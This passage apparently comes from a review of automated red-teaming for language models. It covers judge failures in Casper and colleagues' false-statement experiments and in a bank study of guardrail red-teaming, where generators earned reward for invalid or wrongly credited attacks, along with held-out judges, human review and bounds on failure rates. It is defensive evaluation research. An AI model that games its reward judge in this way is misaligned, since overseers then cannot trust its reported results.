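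**False statements.** In the second experiment, Casper and colleagues asked GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) for interesting facts and had contract workers label 20,000 of the resulting statements, with two labels for each. The workers judged whether a typical person would know the statement to be true or false. After looking at the data, the researchers added a third label, "neither", for opinions, vague remarks and obscure facts. About 60% of the statements were labeled true by common knowledge, 22% false and 18% neither.

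The workers labeled claims by common knowledge, so they marked the false claim that camels store water in their humps as true. Common knowledge is still a reasonable standard for finding blatant falsehoods, but a judge trained on these labels will tend to accept popular misconceptions as true.

As a control, the researchers repeated the last step with a judge trained on CREAK, an existing dataset of true and false claims. They also tried a judge trained on labels from ChatGPT, which agreed with the human labelers on only 54% of the statements. The table shows how often each judge marked GPT-3's statements as false before and after the generator was trained with that judge. The accuracy figures are for false statements in each judge's own validation data.

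| Source of the judge's labels | Accuracy | Marked false before | Marked false after | What the completions contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 44% | 30% | 74% | Political claims, often garbled |
| CREAK | 75% | 61% | 95% | Abuse and descriptions of violence |
| ChatGPT | 63% | 17% | 76% | Abuse or strings resembling code |

The generator trained with the CREAK judge got the highest final score from its judge, but its completions had no apparent tendency to be false, and most weren't claims about the world. The ChatGPT judge failed in the same way. Accuracy on ordinary statements didn't predict these failures. Both judges were more accurate on false statements than the judge trained on people's labels, though the validation data differed. The third label doesn't fully explain the difference either, because the ChatGPT judge also had one.

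Casper and colleagues conclude that human labels were essential. The two failures are convincing, but the evidence that the third judge detected real falsehoods is weaker. The generator trained with that judge wrote prompts mainly about Republicans, Democrats, Russia and Barack Obama, and the researchers say the completions appear to include topics associated with misinformation. But the 74% comes from the same judge that supplied the reward, and the researchers report no human labels for the final completions. Many of the printed examples are too garbled to be true or false.

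They also point out that the labelled data contained hardly any political statements, and take this as a sign that the judge had generalised. But the judge could equally have been unreliable on politics because it had seen so few political statements. Human labels for a few hundred of the final completions would have helped to decide between these explanations.

The evidence for the diversity term is clearer. Without it, the generator in the toxicity experiment wrote prompts made almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of the completions counted as toxic. In the GPT-3 experiment, removing the term made 61 of 100 sampled prompts identical. Some repetition remained even with the term. The GPT-3 experiment used embeddings from a separate text encoder because OpenAI's interface didn't provide activations, so only the toxicity result supports using the target model's own activations.

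Hong and colleagues later compared this approach with their curiosity rewards and found that it produced much less varied prompts. This is probably because it compares prompts only within a batch, so a generator can keep repeating the same varied batch. But Hong and colleagues describe the diversity term as rewarding diverse responses, while Casper and colleagues describe it as comparing prompts, so the comparison may not be exact.

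### Credit for attacks that didn't happen

A judge can also be right that something went wrong but give credit for the wrong thing. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) studied this at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*. They trained a generator to test guardrails, which are filters that check a language model's inputs and outputs. When they reviewed early results by hand, they found that the reward overstated the number of real breaches. They then examined two faults in detail.

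The first concerns tests of a filter that detects personal information. Each test should contain a specific detail, such as a particular phone number, and the generator earns a reward if the filter misses it. If the generator leaves the number out or changes a digit, the filter may appear to have failed when there was nothing for it to find. Leaving the detail out is also much easier than getting it past the filter, so an unchecked reward would teach the generator to leave it out.

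The second error is giving a prompt credit for the wrong goal. In the researchers' made-up example, the goal is to get a cake recipe, and the target instead reveals somebody's email address and phone number. That is a serious failure, but not the one being tested. If the judge counts it as a success, training reinforces the prompt even though it didn't achieve its goal.

| Fault | Check |
|---|---|
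| The prescribed detail is missing or altered | Confirm that the same detail is in the prompt before giving any credit |
| The judge credits an unrelated failure | Give the judge the chosen goal and its criterion, and reject credit for anything else |
| The target returns nothing, or the program can't read the judge's verdict | Score the attempt as unsuccessful and leave it out of training |

The first check must avoid accepting prompts that lack the detail, which rewards invalid attacks, and rejecting valid prompts, which discards useful examples. An older language-model checker accepted 13.5% of the generator's prompts that lacked the detail. Two newer checkers, Claude Opus 4.8 and a commercial decision model called TypeSafe Jev, accepted 3.0% and 2.5%, and also rejected fewer valid prompts.

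To study wrong-goal credit, Liu and colleagues selected 274 successes recorded by Opus 4.8 where the judge's explanation suggested that it might have credited a different failure. One of the researchers read each goal, criterion and reply, and found that in all 274 cases the target had not done what the goal required. Jev rejected 223 (81%) of the same cases.

Jev is also stricter than Opus in general. On a larger set of recorded attacks, it rejected about a third of those that Opus had counted as successes. This strictness explains part of the 81%, but the gap between a third and 81% suggests that Jev also detected many of the mistakes.

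A new judge's agreement with Opus is also an imperfect measure of its accuracy, because a model that copied Opus perfectly would repeat all 274 of its mistakes. Laya, a small model trained on Opus's verdicts, agreed with Opus 92% of the time, compared with 80% for Jev. The researchers didn't report Laya's results on those 274 cases, so its higher agreement doesn't show that it is a better judge than Jev.

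The 274 cases can't show how common such mistakes are, because the researchers searched specifically for mistakes. All the cases come from one financial setting, and one person reviewed them. The experiments used recorded attacks, so they don't show whether a better judge would lead to a better generator.

### A held-out judge and human checks

The simplest safeguard is to score the final prompts with a judge that was not used in training. In the examples that Casper and colleagues print, the CREAK and ChatGPT judges marked completions as false that the judge trained on people's labels did not. A second judge would therefore have exposed both failures without anyone reading a completion. Jev's 223 rejections are further evidence that a different judge can catch the first one's mistakes.

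The second judge has to differ from the first. Huang and colleagues' scoring model and judge had the same design, and their training data came from the same source. When Chouldechova and colleagues selected the best replies with the scoring model instead of the judge, the success rate fell only slightly. The small drop may mean that most of the successes were real, but two models with the same training are also likely to share mistakes. A held-out judge trained on different data, or a fixed rule where one is possible, gives a more useful comparison.

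People are still necessary because two models can make the same mistake. The manual review at the Commonwealth Bank found mistakes by one of the strongest available models, and the ChatGPT labels in Casper and colleagues' experiment were a poor substitute for human ones. But people need clear criteria. The two workers who labelled each GPT-3 statement agreed only 60.5% of the time, and in 11.7% of cases one said true and the other false. Having two reviewers per reply, a written definition of failure and a way to settle disagreements would make the result much easier to trust.

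Checking a random sample is usually enough to estimate how many flagged replies are real failures. The earlier example had 288 flagged replies out of 10,000, and a larger run at the same rates might produce several thousand. If reviewers read 200 of these at random and confirm 62, the estimated share of real failures is 31%, give or take about 6 percentage points.

Missed failures are harder to estimate. In the same example, only about one unflagged reply in 1,000 is a real failure, so a random sample of 200 would probably include none. Reviewers will find more by reading replies that scored just below the threshold, but they will still miss failures that the judge scores very low.

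Reviewers should also sample each target and each method separately. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors this way because some attacks cause more of them than others. For example, strings of nonsense may lead a target to produce irrelevant text that the judge wrongly labels as compliance. A pooled error rate would hide whether one method scores higher only because of the judge's errors.

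### What it means to find nothing

Suppose a trained generator writes 3,000 prompts and none causes a failure. If the true failure rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting it equal to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx 0.001.$$

The result rules out failure rates above about 0.1% with 95% confidence. This bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of prompts. If the judge detects only 90% of failures, the bound on the true rate rises to about 0.11%.

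The independence of the prompts matters more here than the judge's detection rate. If the 3,000 prompts are 30 ideas with 100 rewordings each, and the target resists either all rewordings of an idea or none, the auditor has tested 30 ideas. The bound is then about 10% of the ideas that the generator might produce. Prompts collected during training aren't a suitable sample, because the generator changes as it learns. The auditor should freeze the generator, then draw new prompts.

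Even a perfect sample covers only the prompts that the generator tends to write. Perez and colleagues, for example, used a sampling method that excluded the least likely words at each step, so many possible questions could not appear. A generator with different training can give the opposite result. Yin and colleagues' generator found no successful prompts against GPT-5.6-Terra after training on it directly, but often succeeded after training on a better sequence of targets.

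A rate below 0.1% can also be too high for a widely used model. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues, which start from each query's probability of producing the behaviour, can get more information from a test without failures. For n queries that receive one reply each, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

A few queries with large values of p often account for most of this risk. To predict how large those values will get, the researchers convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Among the riskiest queries, the score should rise in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

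In an invented example with 1,000 test queries, the riskiest has a probability of e⁻⁸, or 0.03%, of eliciting the unwanted behavior, and the tenth riskiest has a probability of e⁻¹⁶, about one in nine million. This test would almost certainly find nothing. But the exponent halves between the tenth riskiest query and the riskiest. If each tenfold increase in the number of queries halves it again, the riskiest of 10,000 queries would have a probability of e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, and the riskiest of 100,000 would have e⁻², or 14%.

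When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts this imprecise are still much more informative than a count of zero. The method tended to overestimate the risk from the worst query, which in a safety test is better than underestimating it. It underestimated that risk only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

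The forecast assumes that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and the misuse experiments assume that attackers don't adapt. An auditor could use the forecast to predict what a frozen generator would find with 100 times as many prompts, but not what users will type or what a generator will find after further training.
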